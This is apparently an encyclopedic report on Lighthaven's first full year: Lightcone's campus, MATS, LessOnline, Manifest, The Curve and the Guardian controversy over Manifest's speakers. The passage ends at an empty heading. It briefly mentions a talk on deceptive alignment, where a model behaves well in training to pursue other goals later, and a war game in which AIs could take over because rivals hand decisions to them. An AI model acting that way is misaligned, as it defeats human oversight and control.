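# Lighthaven in 2024: the first full year of a Berkeley campus for rationalist and AI safety events

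## The campus, its owner and its programmes

Lighthaven is an event campus in Berkeley, California. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure (Lightcone) converted it from a former hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, and opened it for bookings in 2023. In 2024, its first full year, the campus hosted a research fellowship, conferences and other gatherings. The best known were LessOnline, Manifest, The Curve and a summer camp. That year the estate of the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sued Lightcone, and the Guardian criticised Lightcone over speakers at Manifest. Lightcone ended the year asking the public for $3 million.

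Most people who use the campus belong to one or more of three overlapping communities: rationalists, people working on AI safety, and effective altruists. Rationalists study how to reason and make decisions better. Their community grew up around the online forum LessWrong and related blogs, and many of its members fear that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

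Lightcone builds places for these people to meet, first online and later in person. According to the EA Forum's entry *Lightcone Infrastructure*, it built the version of LessWrong that went live in 2017 and the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for research. In its 2024 year-end appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone called itself the "primary infrastructure provider for the rationality and AI safety communities". Oliver Habryka had by then run it for seven years and hired about one person a year, for a core team of seven. He hires generalists on principle, and the people who had built the website also managed the hotel's year-long renovation.

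Lightcone began turning to physical spaces in 2021. In interviews, LessWrong users kept telling the team that they had trouble finding collaborators and getting good feedback quickly. No new website feature would do much about either problem, and a year of pandemic lockdown had just made both worse. Lightcone ran an office in downtown Berkeley for a year or two, then bought the hotel for $16.5 million.

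When the work was done, Lightcone Infrastructure announced in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* (2023) that anyone could rent the campus, at roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for a retreat or conference. Groups whose work Lightcone thought good for the world could get large discounts or pay nothing. One reader on the EA Forum asked whether there was a moral difference between this campus and Wytham Abbey, an English manor house whose purchase by an EA charity had drawn angry criticism. Another replied that Lightcone had at least been open about its plans from early on.

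### A hotel rebuilt for conversation

The site has seven buildings, named alphabetically from the Atrium to the Guesthouse, which is a block away. The Bayes House has a room for sessions of up to 60 people and gardens for more than 200. The Extension has a second 60-person room and a gym, and the Farmhouse is a common space with an outdoor bar. The buildings have at least 34 bedrooms and, by Habryka's count, 100 beds, so guests share bedrooms at full events.

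Lightcone's 2024 appeal gives the campus's floor area as about 30,000 square feet near the top and 20,000 much further down. Habryka repeated the 30,000 figure in a comment under the appeal, and Lightcone used it again in its December 2025 fundraising post. The 20,000 figure is probably a mistake, though all the figures come from the owner.

Habryka's main design idea is to keep conversations small. At an ordinary conference, he argues, people have to stand and talk in hallways, where nothing limits the size of a group. A good conversation can grow to twenty people or more, most of whom can only listen. Lighthaven instead has many nooks, indoors and out, some with firepits. A nook stops being comfortable at about eight people, so growing groups split, and conversations usually stay between two and six people. The nooks also have to be private enough for a quiet talk and open enough that people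 can find whoever they are looking for.

Habryka credits much of this to the architect Christopher Alexander, whose *A Pattern Language* (1977) catalogues recurring problems in buildings and towns and recommends a solution to each. One pattern is the alcove, a small space at the edge of a common room where one or two people can withdraw without leaving the group.

He had run the first EA Global conference and the series that followed, and his case for the nooks rests mostly on that experience and on what organisers told him. The numbers he offers are ratings from conferences where Lightcone "managed to sneak in a question" about the venue. The median score was 10 out of 10 and the mean was 9.4, but Lightcone did not say which conferences these were or how many people answered. People who have just enjoyed a weekend with friends also tend to rate the venue generously. The number of responses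 is known for LessOnline in 2025, where 360 of the more than 600 attendees filled in the feedback form and gave the venue 9.1 on average.

None of these ratings compares Lighthaven with other venues. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, could make a rough comparison, because it had used other offices before it took over the whole campus for work and lodging in early 2024. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that the median scholar thought the office a significant part of the programme's value, but that Lighthaven was not noticeably more important to its scholars than earlier offices had been to previous scholars. The comparison is weak because the question set the office against the rest of the programme, which MATS believes had improved in the meantime, and because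 many of the scholars had never worked in an office before.

In their comments, some scholars called the place perfect, but some mentors found it hard to work there. One complained of having to meet scholars "in a public area without a table, on a couch", another got less done there than at other offices because people kept interrupting, and a third found it "good for informal interactions; not great for work". These complaints are largely unsurprising for a building designed around sofas and chance encounters. A shortage of private rooms is a bigger problem for a ten-week research programme than for a weekend conference.

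### The calendar of 2024

Several of the year's bookings came from outside the rationalist community. EAGxBerkeley, a regional EA conference, charged $100 a ticket, and its organisers planned for around 500 people. The Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes the idea of human progress, held its first Progress Conference there. The invitation-only event expected more than 200 guests, and its keynote speakers were Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen, Jason Crawford and Steven Pinker. The Foresight Institute, which supports work on high-impact technologies, held its Vision Weekend at several sites, including Lighthaven. The dates for LessOnline and Manifest come from the list of posts on the AI Alignment Forum's *Lighthaven* page.

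| Dates in 2024 | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January to 15 March | MATS winter programme | Training in AI safety research |
| 31 May to 2 June | LessOnline | Blogging and online writing |
| Early June | Summer camp | Informal sessions between two conferences |
| 7 to 9 June | Manifest | Prediction markets, where people trade on future events |
| 28 August to 3 September | ILIAD | Mathematical research on alignment |
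| 7 to 8 September | EAGxBerkeley | Effective altruism in the western United States |
| 18 to 19 October | Progress Conference | Human progress, in policy, technology and media |
| November | The Curve | The future of AI |
| 6 to 8 December | Vision Weekend | Emerging technologies |

The campus was out of operation for a substantial part of the year, by Lightcone's account, which may explain some of the empty weeks.

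MATS was the longest of these bookings by far. It had 429 applicants and took 63, five of whom worked entirely remotely. The others did research under a mentor for ten weeks, with a dozen guest seminars and a final two-day symposium where each scholar gave a ten-minute talk. A weekly reading and discussion group on AI strategy covered questions such as how hard alignment is and what governments could do. The group had limited success. The median scholar went to four of the seven meetings, and about half would have preferred fewer.

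The results look better on the problem that first led Lightcone into property. Over the programme, the median scholar gained five professional contacts and five people they could imagine working with. Those counts include fellow scholars, and some of the new contacts must have come from dinners at other Berkeley offices and an EA conference that many scholars attended. Remote scholars gained less. This is some evidence that bringing people together in Berkeley helps, but there is rather less evidence that any particular building does.

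ILIAD was smaller and more specialised. Its organisers wanted to put alignment on firmer mathematical foundations, and they gave free tickets to researchers who applied. Participants could propose and lead their own sessions. There were also organised tracks, including one on singular learning theory, which uses geometry and statistics to study how neural networks learn, and one on agent foundations, which draws on logic, economics and game theory to work out what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals.

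About 120 people came to ILIAD. Its organisers also tried to turn the week's work into a journal, because they thought abstract alignment research had no good home in academic publishing. They published nine workshop papers about eight months later. "We took way too long," they wrote, and set themselves a two-month limit for the next issue. They had assigned reviewers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their field. The delay is weak evidence about the venue, but the papers at least give outsiders more to read and judge than most conferences do.

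After the Progress Conference, the Roots of Progress Institute also collected attendees' essays, including one by the blogger Noah Smith on how long economic growth can last. Habryka said in late 2024 that the organisers of every annual conference held at Lighthaven wanted to come back, and some did. ILIAD returned in August 2025. The Roots of Progress Institute booked a third year for October 2026, which is better evidence of the venue's quality than feedback scores.

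### The river and the shore

Habryka planned to do more than rent out rooms. He wanted people on the campus for four lengths of stay: visitors for a weekend, fellows for weeks, visiting researchers for months, and researchers or whole organisations for years. Each group was supposed to supply people for the next, with Lightcone choosing who stayed. He compared the new arrivals to a river and those who stayed to the sediment that builds up into a shore.

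By late 2024 the campus had many visitors but few long-term residents. Lightcone was concentrating on the first two groups, and it named six people it supported on campus more or less permanently: John Wentworth, David Lorell, Adam Scholl, Aysja Johnson, Gene Smith and Ben Korpan. Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, also led one of the tracks at ILIAD, an event that brought visitors to the campus.

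Most of the first big cohort of fellows left Lighthaven. MATS accepted 36 of its winter scholars for an extension of several months. According to Rocket and colleagues, 56% of them went to an office in London, 11% went to FAR Labs, another office in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely. MATS had its own reasons for this arrangement, and one cohort proves little, but Lighthaven can't count on a fellowship for residents if it already has somewhere else to send its fellows.

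Some people also stayed for shorter periods. In a comment under the 2024 appeal, one donor described moving across the country that spring with a week's notice and one suitcase, and renting a basement room at Lighthaven for about a month. The donor remembered the company of others in coworking sessions and late-night talks by the fire.

Habryka also hoped the campus would one day house a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre for research on humanity's long-term prospects, which closed in 2024. He half-jokingly called it an "FHI of the West". The FTX lawsuit made Lightcone a poor home for a new institute, and he planned to build one slowly once the suit was over.

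Habryka proposed judging the campus by what people write. He thinks it usually takes three or four years of meeting and talking in person to get from a first visit to LessWrong to contributing seriously there, if it happens at all. He therefore expects a good campus to lead, after a delay, to better research and writing on LessWrong and elsewhere. He had seen a small example at an earlier Lightcone retreat, where the essayist Gwern wrote a widely read story about an AI takeover, partly because others there said they found a sudden takeover hard to picture. In late 2024 Habryka wrote that he felt optimistic about Lighthaven but that it would take another two to three years to tell whether it was working, which means between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. He did not say what measure he would use or what result would count as failure, so the verdict will be easy to dispute.

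In its next account, in December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure called 2025 the venue's busiest year so far. Habryka guessed that 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area that year had taken place at events there, though nobody could check this figure. He conceded that there was little interesting new evidence on whether LessWrong was producing intellectual progress.

The most direct evidence came from Inkhaven, a residency for which 41 writers paid to spend November 2025 at Lighthaven and publish a blog post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month. Their posts received an average score of 50 from readers' votes, against 27.8 for the rest, and 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts were theirs. An Inkhaven post was therefore about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20, though Lightcone put the figure at twice.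 The campus clearly changed what appeared on the site, but the scores measure what LessWrong's readers enjoy rather than the value of the posts as research, and the writers had signed up to publish daily for only one month. One reader whom Lightcone quoted found the site much livelier as a result and wished the writers would all keep going.

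## LessOnline, the summer camp, Manifest and The Curve

From 31 May to 9 June 2024, Lighthaven hosted two festivals with a summer camp in between. Lightcone ran the first festival, LessOnline, for people who write and read blogs. The prediction market company Manifold ran the second, Manifest, with Manifund, a charitable funder that shares a founder with Manifold. Anyone could buy a ticket to one, two or all three events. In November one of Manifest's organisers ran The Curve at Lighthaven, a smaller conference on the future of AI where most guests came by invitation.

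### LessOnline

LessOnline grew out of Manifest. Manifold held the first Manifest at Lighthaven in September 2023, and Lightcone's staff enjoyed it. When Manifold asked to come back, Lightcone decided to put on its own festival the weekend before the next Manifest. The staff expected 200 to 400 people and wanted it to feel like a private retreat for 60.

In *LessOnline Festival Updates Thread*, Ben Pace hoped to bring together LessWrong's rationalists, readers and writers of rational fiction, and bloggers on economics, history, statistics and finance. In rational fiction, clever characters solve problems that readers could have solved from the same clues. Some of the bloggers had little to do with LessWrong, but Pace thought they too were trying to work out how the world fits together and writing about it at length.

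A ticket cost $400 minus one cent for each point of the buyer's LessWrong karma, the score users earn when others vote for their posts and comments. Someone with 5,000 points would pay $350, someone with 500 would pay $395, and someone with 40,000 would get in free, so the formula saved occasional commenters very little. Prices were due to go up by $100 in mid-May.

Lightcone also openly gave more than 100 free tickets to people it invited. At least one reader felt less willing to pay after learning this. Pace replied that the invitations helped start a new event and showed what sort of writing it was for. The reader then attributed the reaction to a wish for status, and estimated a 65% chance that they would have bought a ticket anyway had they been available that weekend.

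By late May, 270 people had signed up, and Pace thought the campus could hold about 700. If most of the invited guests accepted, perhaps a third of the crowd had not paid. One attendee later put the size at between one and three "monkeyspheres". A monkeysphere is the number of people one person can keep track of, usually put at about 150, so the estimate is consistent with 270 attendees but also with 400.

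Parents could bring children, whose tickets cost $50 each. Daycare ran on the campus from 10 am to 7 pm and cost about $10 an hour if parents booked ahead and $30 if they didn't.

Pace had arranged some sessions beforehand, but most of the schedule started empty and anyone could add to it. LessOnline's schedule ended up with about 150 entries in eight spaces, which held from seven to 100 people. That was more than one session for every two people who had signed up by late May.

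Many of the sessions were about writing. The philosopher Agnes Callard gave one called "What is Inquisitive Writing?", Patrick McKenzie covered the business of newsletters, and Sarah Constantin helped people write their first "fact post". The bloggers Scott Alexander, Scott Sumner and Scott Aaronson shared a session called "Scott Land". In other sessions, people could learn why they don't fall through the floor, or how to deadlift, dance with a partner or keep a nonprofit's accounts. The program also included an informal Shabbat service on Friday, a trip to Catholic Mass on Sunday and "An atheist's guide to prayer".

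Only about one session in ten dealt with AI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, spoke about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so it can pursue other goals later. Another attendee offered a session called "Why it's irrational to worry about AI doom".

The schedule makes the festival look a little fuller than it was, because a poorly attended talk takes up as much space on it as a popular one. *Reflections on Less Online* is by an attendee who crossed the country to be there and whose talk on modifying old cartridge games drew a tiny audience. People kept saying afterwards that they had meant to come but had forgotten or had a clash. Other sessions were overcrowded. The account notes that fan conventions deal with this by scheduling their most popular events at the same time, but that this doesn't work when anyone can schedule anything.

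The same author spent much more time than at other conventions talking in the common areas, and found this more rewarding than the sessions. People left laptops lying around without worry. The author made more new personal connections that week than in the previous seven years. This is one enthusiast's account, but it includes complaints. The crowd was 80% to 90% male, the dormitories needed better air conditioning, and speakers had no lecterns or microphones. The author's name badge showed a legal name that nobody there would recognise, even though Lightcone had advertised LessOnline as a chance to meet people known only by their usernames.

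Before the festival, Pace wrote that his estimate of the chance of a second one had gone from 80% to 50% to 99% to 30%. He said a second festival would depend on how the first went and whether Lightcone could raise money. He had some reason for doubt. In 2021 he had organised a private summit for 60 people that he thought might become annual. A year later Lightcone ran a hurried successor in the Bahamas for 80 to 100 people, then opened its Berkeley offices as a more permanent version, and then gave the whole thing up.

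LessOnline returned in 2025 with more than 600 attendees. In an undated announcement, probably for one of the later festivals, Pace expected about 700 people over the weekend, the most he had thought the campus could hold.

### The summer camp

The camp ran from 3 to 7 June, and the organisers deliberately planned very little. They supplied the campus and some tools, and left the guests to come up with workshops, tournaments and games. Manifest (2024) advertised shared work during the day, with fireside chats and karaoke at night. The camp had its own ticket, but anyone who bought tickets to all three events together saved $200.

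Manifest's organisers called the whole stretch an experiment. They thought ten days together might lead to more lasting friendships and collaborations than a weekend could. They had no obvious way to test this, and the best evidence is again *Reflections on Less Online*, whose author stayed for the camp. The crowd seemed to be mostly LessWrong people waiting for the next festival, so people kept meeting each other and could continue a conversation from one day to the next. The author thought this was a large part of what the extra days added.

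Several activities in that account are not on LessOnline's schedule, so they were probably part of the camp. They include a hackathon, a marshmallow fight, a game called Hot Seat, and a dense course on trading. In Hot Seat, each player spends a few minutes answering very personal questions. Ricki Heicklen, whom the author thought a fantastic teacher, taught the trading course. The author dropped out of it halfway through because of exhaustion, clashes with other events, and a nearly broken toe.

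A few days after the talk on cartridge games, the author gave a comic rant about modern technology. To secure an audience this time, the author scheduled it straight after the marshmallow fight, in the same room, expecting that people would find it easier to stay than to leave. The room was mostly full, but few of the people there worked in technology, and the author wasn't sure how many of the jokes they found funny.

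### Manifest

Manifest began as a festival for people who enjoy betting in prediction markets, where prices serve as forecasts. About 250 people came to the first one in 2023, and the organisers aimed for 500 to 700 at the festival on 7 to 9 June 2024.

Standard Manifest tickets cost $399 until mid-May, when the price was due to rise to $499. Manifest's ticket page (2024) offered students half price, and supporters could pay extra. Anyone could get a refund for any reason up to a week after the festival ended. People could also get 10% off by handing over 20,000 mana, the play money that Manifold's users bet with.

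Rachel Weinberg, Saul Munn and Austin Chen, who cofounded both Manifold and Manifund, organised the festival. In *Manifesting Manifest*, Weinberg (2024) credits much of the festival's character to Chen, her husband. His principles were that everyone should be invited, every attendee should contribute and every activity should be allowed. He had a personal reason for inviting everyone, because EA Global, the main effective altruism conference, had rejected him the first time he applied.

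Weinberg puts attendance at about 600, within the target range and more than twice the 2023 figure. She was 21 at the time and Munn was 20. A week before Manifest, the name badges had not arrived, some speakers had not said what they would do with their slots, and people kept buying tickets, so the food looked likely to run out. The campus was still laid out for another event. Once Manifest started, volunteers did most of the work. The organisers walked around looking for problems, and expected bad news whenever they met each other, but found few.

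The programme mixed invited speakers with sessions run by attendees. Weinberg admits that the theme had always been loose. The organisers had described the 2023 festival as being about forecasting, but it covered many other subjects, so in 2024 they widened the description to "predictions, markets, and mechanisms". The new description covered talks by Byrne Hobart on discount rates and Jay Baxter on Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts. Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson, who argued about humanist culture versus the culture of science and technology, were harder to fit under it. *Reflections on Less Online* also describes a night market, which its writer realised only afterwards had been mostly for jobs.

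Attendees generally liked the festival. In 2023 the median score on the feedback form was 10 out of 10, from 152 responses. After the 2024 festival, Weinberg wrote that negative feedback was a small minority, though it stayed with her for days, and that the happiest attendees said they had found their tribe. She calls her own piece a "glowing review", and several bloggers also published warm reviews. Objections to some of the guests began before the festival and came largely from people who judged it by its speaker list.

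*Reflections on Less Online* describes a difference between the two crowds, noticed by the one attendee known to have moved between them. The attendee stayed for Manifest's first day before flying home and was surprised to find that "techbros" really existed, having thought the word was a caricature. The attendee had met only a few of the newcomers and didn't put much weight on this.

### The Curve

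On holiday after Manifest, Weinberg and Chen spent most of the journey discussing other events they could run. By the autumn, Weinberg was looking for sponsors for The Curve, at $10,000 each. The pitch to sponsors, *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, was named after the length limit on a tweet and promised longer and better arguments about AI than people were having online.

The Curve ran from 22 to 24 November 2024. The organisers planned for 150 people, the great majority by invitation, from AI companies, safety research, policy, journalism, universities and venture capital. They wanted people who thought AI development should slow down, people who wanted more progress, and supporters of open-source AI. About 220 people came, according to Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025).

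Kevin Roose of the New York Times and Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, were guests and described the weekend on their podcast, Hard Fork. A poster on one wall had timelines running to 2280, where guests could pin their guesses for when various things would happen. Roose was surprised by how many people guessed that a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, would arrive in the 2030s or 2040s. He also met someone who had stopped saving for retirement because they thought money would soon mean nothing.

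The session Newton found most memorable was a question-and-answer hour called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". Its host, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been warning for a couple of decades about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also attended, and wrote in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024) that the session showed him how far his views differed from Yudkowsky's and left him wondering how Yudkowsky could explain himself better. Roose half-seriously suggested making a really good film about AI doom.

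Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expected rapid change, debated a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, who thought AI was more like a normal technology. Newton joked that it felt like an argument over whether superintelligence would arrive in 2026 or 2028. Other sessions included a panel on journalism and a screening of a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI bill.

Roose and Mowshowitz both called Kokotajlo's war game, which took about three hours, a highlight. Each player took a role, such as OpenAI, Elon Musk or the Chinese government. The group worked through the next few years in stages, deciding at each one how everyone would react to what AI could do by then. Dice settled some questions. In the game Roose watched, the Russian player tried to steal a leading model, and Musk persuaded Donald Trump to nationalise the top three American AI companies and put Musk in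 charge.

Mowshowitz began the game as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. When a dice roll went against him in a power struggle over a merged national AI project, he carried on as Musk. His side tried to warn the president that the AIs might not be safe, but the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and never answered. Humanity came out well, but by Mowshowitz's account only because an early dice roll had made the AIs benevolent. If they had been hostile, they would hardly have needed to trick anyone, because each player had a reason to hand decisions to them before a rival did.

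A game like this shows what informed people find plausible, but it can't show what will happen, because its designer chooses the assumptions and dice decide some of the outcomes. Roose was struck that players who take part in real discussions of AI policy treated nationalisation within about two years as a serious possibility.

The organisers had less success getting opponents to argue. Newton, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, found the conference "highly useful" but a bit one-sided, and did not think he had heard anyone call for faster AI development. Roose thought AI safety people were by far the largest group. Mowshowitz had looked forward to fierce arguments with accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, but got something close to a normal Lighthaven conference. He partly blamed himself for not seeking the arguments out. One guest who seemed maddening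 online turned out to be "totally reasonable and great" in person.

Other guests saw more variety. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, said that the mix of "tribes" made the conference far more interesting than ones where people reinforce each other's ideas. The organisers chose that quotation to advertise the next conference, so it should count for less than the three accounts by journalists and bloggers, which agree with each other. The two views are compatible, because attendees can disagree widely about what to do even if hardly any of them think the danger is imaginary.

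The weekend most clearly affected Newton, who left intending to take AI more seriously and focus more of his reporting on it. Within about two weeks he published a column arguing that AI is "real and dangerous" and criticising people who dismiss it, above all the psychologist Gary Marcus. Roose said that his view of where AI was heading had hardly changed, but that he no longer believed anyone who doubted the sincerity of the people worried about it.

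The Curve also helped inspire the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank that brings experts together and publishes analysis for a general audience. Weinberg founded it with Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Steve Newman. Newman had led a session called "Combatting polarization in AI discourse" at LessOnline that June.

The institute and Manifund held a second Curve at Lighthaven in October 2025, planned for 250 people, who could apply or be invited. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* has a single guest list for 2024 and 2025, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, the union leader Randi Weingarten, and Gary Marcus. Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for the right-wing programme War Room, meant it fairly kindly when he called The Curve "an incubator for ideological mutants" in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*.

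The Golden Gate Institute for AI dropped open applications for the third Curve (2 to 4 October 2026). It announced speakers including a cofounder of Anthropic and a former White House adviser on AI.

### Open tickets and invitations

Within six months, Weinberg had helped run a festival meant to be open to everyone and a conference that chose most of its guests. The two served different purposes. LessOnline and Manifest were for people who already enjoyed the same blogs or the same kind of betting, and who would find a festival and pay for it themselves. Open tickets did not produce a very mixed crowd, at least at LessOnline, but the organisers mainly wanted people who would get on well and put on sessions for one another.

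The Curve's organisers wanted people who disagreed about AI and had some influence over it. Accelerationists and government officials are unlikely to buy tickets to a weekend with Yudkowsky, so the organisers have to invite them. In 2024 they brought in influential journalists and some sceptics, but few people who wanted AI development to go faster. Those people were the most important absentees because the conference, unlike LessOnline, was meant to bring the opposing sides together.

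## The Guardian article and the dispute over Manifest's speakers

On 16 June 2024, a week after Manifest ended, the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was by then in prison for fraud. The group in the headline was Lightcone.

Published replies quote and summarise the article, often to attack it, so they may leave out some of its evidence. One of the most hostile is Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), by someone who attended the festival. According to this reply, Wilson and Winston claimed that Lightcone had bought Lighthaven with FTX money and that conferences there had given a platform to racists, misogynists and eugenicists.

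In the argument that followed, mostly on the EA Forum, people often conflated three questions: whether the reporters had the money and the organisations right, whether the guests held the views attributed to them, and whether Manifold should have invited them. The reporters could be wrong about who owned the hotel but right that a guest was racist, and people who agreed about a guest's views could still disagree about whether to invite him.

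### Money and organisations

Wilson and Winston made several plain errors. They called Manifund a prediction market, though it gives out charitable grants. They also named Lightcone as the sole member of the company that owned the campus, when the sole member was another nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. Habryka corrected this on Twitter, along with a mistake about his own role in the company. He added that no FTX money had gone into buying the campus and that he had never received the reporters' request for comment.

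The Guardian amended the article on 17 June, which Quillette's writer thought too slow. A forum thread called *WE DEMAND A CORRECTION TO uh various minor nitpicks* quotes the correction note. The Guardian added Habryka's response about the money and described a document he had supplied. An FTX affiliate had put down a $1 million deposit on the hotel and later got it back. Habryka said the money had never entered Lightcone's bank account. Lightcone had also received grants from FTX, which the estate was suing to recover, so the headline did not depend on the hotel alone.

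The Guardian grouped Lightcone's circle under the label TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three related movements. It wrote that these movements had influence with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen. Quillette objected that many of these people oppose one another. Most rationalists fear the technology Altman is building, and Andreessen is the main patron of the accelerationists. The objection is fair but has little bearing on Manifest, which deliberately invited both camps.

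An attendee who uses the pseudonym Maniano was already drafting a review when the article came out. In *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets*, Maniano (2024) called the article flawed. Maniano had seen no strong evidence that Lightcone's team had done anything wrong, and complained that the Guardian's earlier articles had tied effective altruism to people with little connection to it, such as Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for people to have more children and do not call themselves effective altruists. But Maniano agreed with Wilson and Winston that the events had given a platform to many problematic people.

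### What the guests had said

Maniano counted eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest who were interested in eugenics or "human biodiversity". The second term usually refers to the belief that racial groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, and critics call it scientific racism. Maniano did not list the eight or report what each had said, so readers cannot check the count. The documented evidence varies widely among the people named in the dispute.

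The evidence is strongest for Richard Hanania, a political writer. In the early 2010s he published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym, which HuffPost catalogued in 2023. He has apologised and described his change of mind in an essay, "My Journey Out of Extremism". The Quillette article places his current beliefs much closer to mainstream liberalism and notes that he spends much of his time mocking the populist right.

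Hanania's critics doubted that he had changed enough and pointed to a tweet from 2023. Prosecutors had charged Daniel Penny, a white man, over the death of Jordan Neely, a homeless Black man, on the New York subway. (A jury later acquitted Penny.) He responded to the charges by tweeting that "these people are animals", whether they harassed people on subways or walked around in suits.

Many readers took "these people" to mean Black people. Hanania told one participant in the discussion under *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* (2024) that he had meant criminals and those who make excuses for them. He called it an "unthinking tweet in the moment" and admitted he knew how it looked. Another participant was 75% confident that he had not meant Black people. Jeff Kaufman thought it more likely than not that Hanania expected many readers to think he meant Black people, and welcomed that. Nobody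 can settle what he intended, but even by his own account he called a group of people animals, and he had left the tweet up.

Some of the charges against Hanania were wrong. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, accused him of thinking they/them pronouns were worse than genocide. In the essay Wildeford was referring to, Hanania asked why he and others get angrier about such things than about far more important ones. Wildeford withdrew the example but still wanted nothing to do with any community that included Hanania.

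The label "eugenicist" is harder to assess for Jonathan Anomaly, a philosopher who wrote a paper called "Defending Eugenics". He chose the word himself, but Quillette's writer points out that he uses it for choosing a partner with traits one would like in one's children, or for screening embryos, while many readers will think of forced sterilisation and murder. A reporter who uses the word without explaining this gives readers the wrong idea of what Anomaly defends, even if they would also object to embryo screening.

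Quillette's summary of the evidence about Razib Khan, who writes about genetics, is that he wrote articles for a right-wing magazine and a letter to the white-nationalist site VDare. Where he published is weak evidence of his views without the contents of the letter. At Manifest he spoke about the future of genomics, which Weinberg counted as a prediction and therefore on topic.

Brian Chau, who ran an accelerationist nonprofit, had called George Floyd a domestic abuser. Floyd was the Black man whose murder by a police officer in 2020 set off worldwide protests. Quillette's writer replied that Floyd had been convicted of armed robbery and that the difference was not very meaningful. This is a poor defence, because a robbery conviction doesn't make anyone a domestic abuser, and Chau's accusation was still false.

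The Guardian also described the economist Robin Hanson, a pioneer of prediction markets, as misogynistic. Maniano thought this was a bit unfair, though he said Hanson had written some things "in bad taste".

### What happened at the festival

Maniano wrote more about other attendees than about the guests. Maniano found most people extremely friendly and had too many interesting conversations to count. But some attendees kept testing whether strangers would welcome talk about race, often by professing an interest in "demographics" or using an offensive word. Maniano believed the controversial guests had attracted these attendees.

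Many of them went on to a party at the house of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger whom Maniano describes as opposed to democracy and equality. Yarvin did not attend Manifest, and the party was not part of it. Maniano found the talk about race at the party only slightly worse than what people said at Manifest after midnight, but heard much more hostility to transgender people.

In his reply, *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, Austin Chen (2024) argued that most of the sessions and guests were uncontroversial. He printed Saturday's schedule and the names of all 57 special guests so that readers could judge for themselves. A commenter called Jason looked at the sign-ups for four Saturday sessions by guests he considered controversial, though he was tentative about one of them. Each session had between 57 and 86 sign-ups and ranked first or second in its time slot. Habryka answered that the four made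 up only about 4% of the festival's roughly 7,000 sign-ups. Both figures can be right, because sessions on genetics and birth rates were popular but made up a small part of a large programme.

The feedback forms do not show how common the unpleasant conversations were. Among 234 responses, Chen found 15 complaints about the people, the "edgy" people or the mix of attendees, and two of them made him feel that the organisers had fallen short. Maniano also filled in the form but, as far as they could recall, did not mention the problem. The form had no question about bigotry, and anyone who stayed away because of the guest list never saw it.

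### Why Manifold invited them

Chen had defended Hanania's invitation before. In September 2023 a speaker withdrew from the first Manifest because of it, and Chen replied in a letter that Manifold (2023) published. Chen wrote that he had found Hanania courteous, and that Hanania had promoted prediction markets and worked with Manifold on a forecasting tournament. Hanania had also renounced his old views, and Chen believed in second chances. Chen wanted the conference, like Manifold's website, to be a place where people could disagree productively. He thought the speaker could argue their case better by attending, and asked them to imagine a conference where every speaker agreed with Hanania.

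Hanania's role in the programme nevertheless shrank. According to one commenter, his planned debate at the 2023 festival did not go ahead because of political pressure. Nathan Young, another commenter, said he had helped start the discussions that led the organisers to drop Hanania as a speaker. Hanania, who was at the centre of the dispute, attended the 2024 festival as a special guest but did not give a talk.

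Chen took responsibility for about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests. He looked for notable people who had something interesting to share, would enjoy the festival, and would appeal to many attendees. Anomaly had impressed him with a talk on screening embryos for traits that depend on many genes. He liked the Collinses' books and shared their wish for more children. He invited Chau partly to debate Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Another Manifold cofounder had invited Khan and the physicist Steve Hsu.

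Chen did not endorse everything these people believed. He found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful and would not have invited him based on those alone. He argued that a guest's contribution matters more than their worst statements, and that meeting in person reminds people that their opponents are human. He also argued that prediction markets need people who disagree, because every bet has two sides. This last point is true, but it supports inviting people with a mix of views rather than any particular person.

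TracingWoodgrains, a writer who presented at Manifest, valued Hanania for challenging his right-wing readers on subjects such as factory farming and immigration. A right-wing commenter called burner said that Hanania and Hanson were the foremost advocates of prediction markets on the right, and that excluding them would make people like burner uncomfortable. Another commenter doubted that Hanania could win over many conservatives while constantly telling them how much contempt he has for them.

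A couple of months before the festival, the organisers had worried that they had invited too many controversial people. Chen feared that reasonable people would stop coming, and that the more extreme crowd left behind would put off still more of them. To prevent this, he added guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and he later thought he could have done more of this.

Rubi J. Hudson, who works on prediction, replied that adding kind philosophers to the guest list would not solve the problem. Hudson argued that people worry about how many racists attend, not what proportion of the guests they make up, because friends and colleagues will see going to a festival with racists as a sign of tolerating them.

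### What an invitation means

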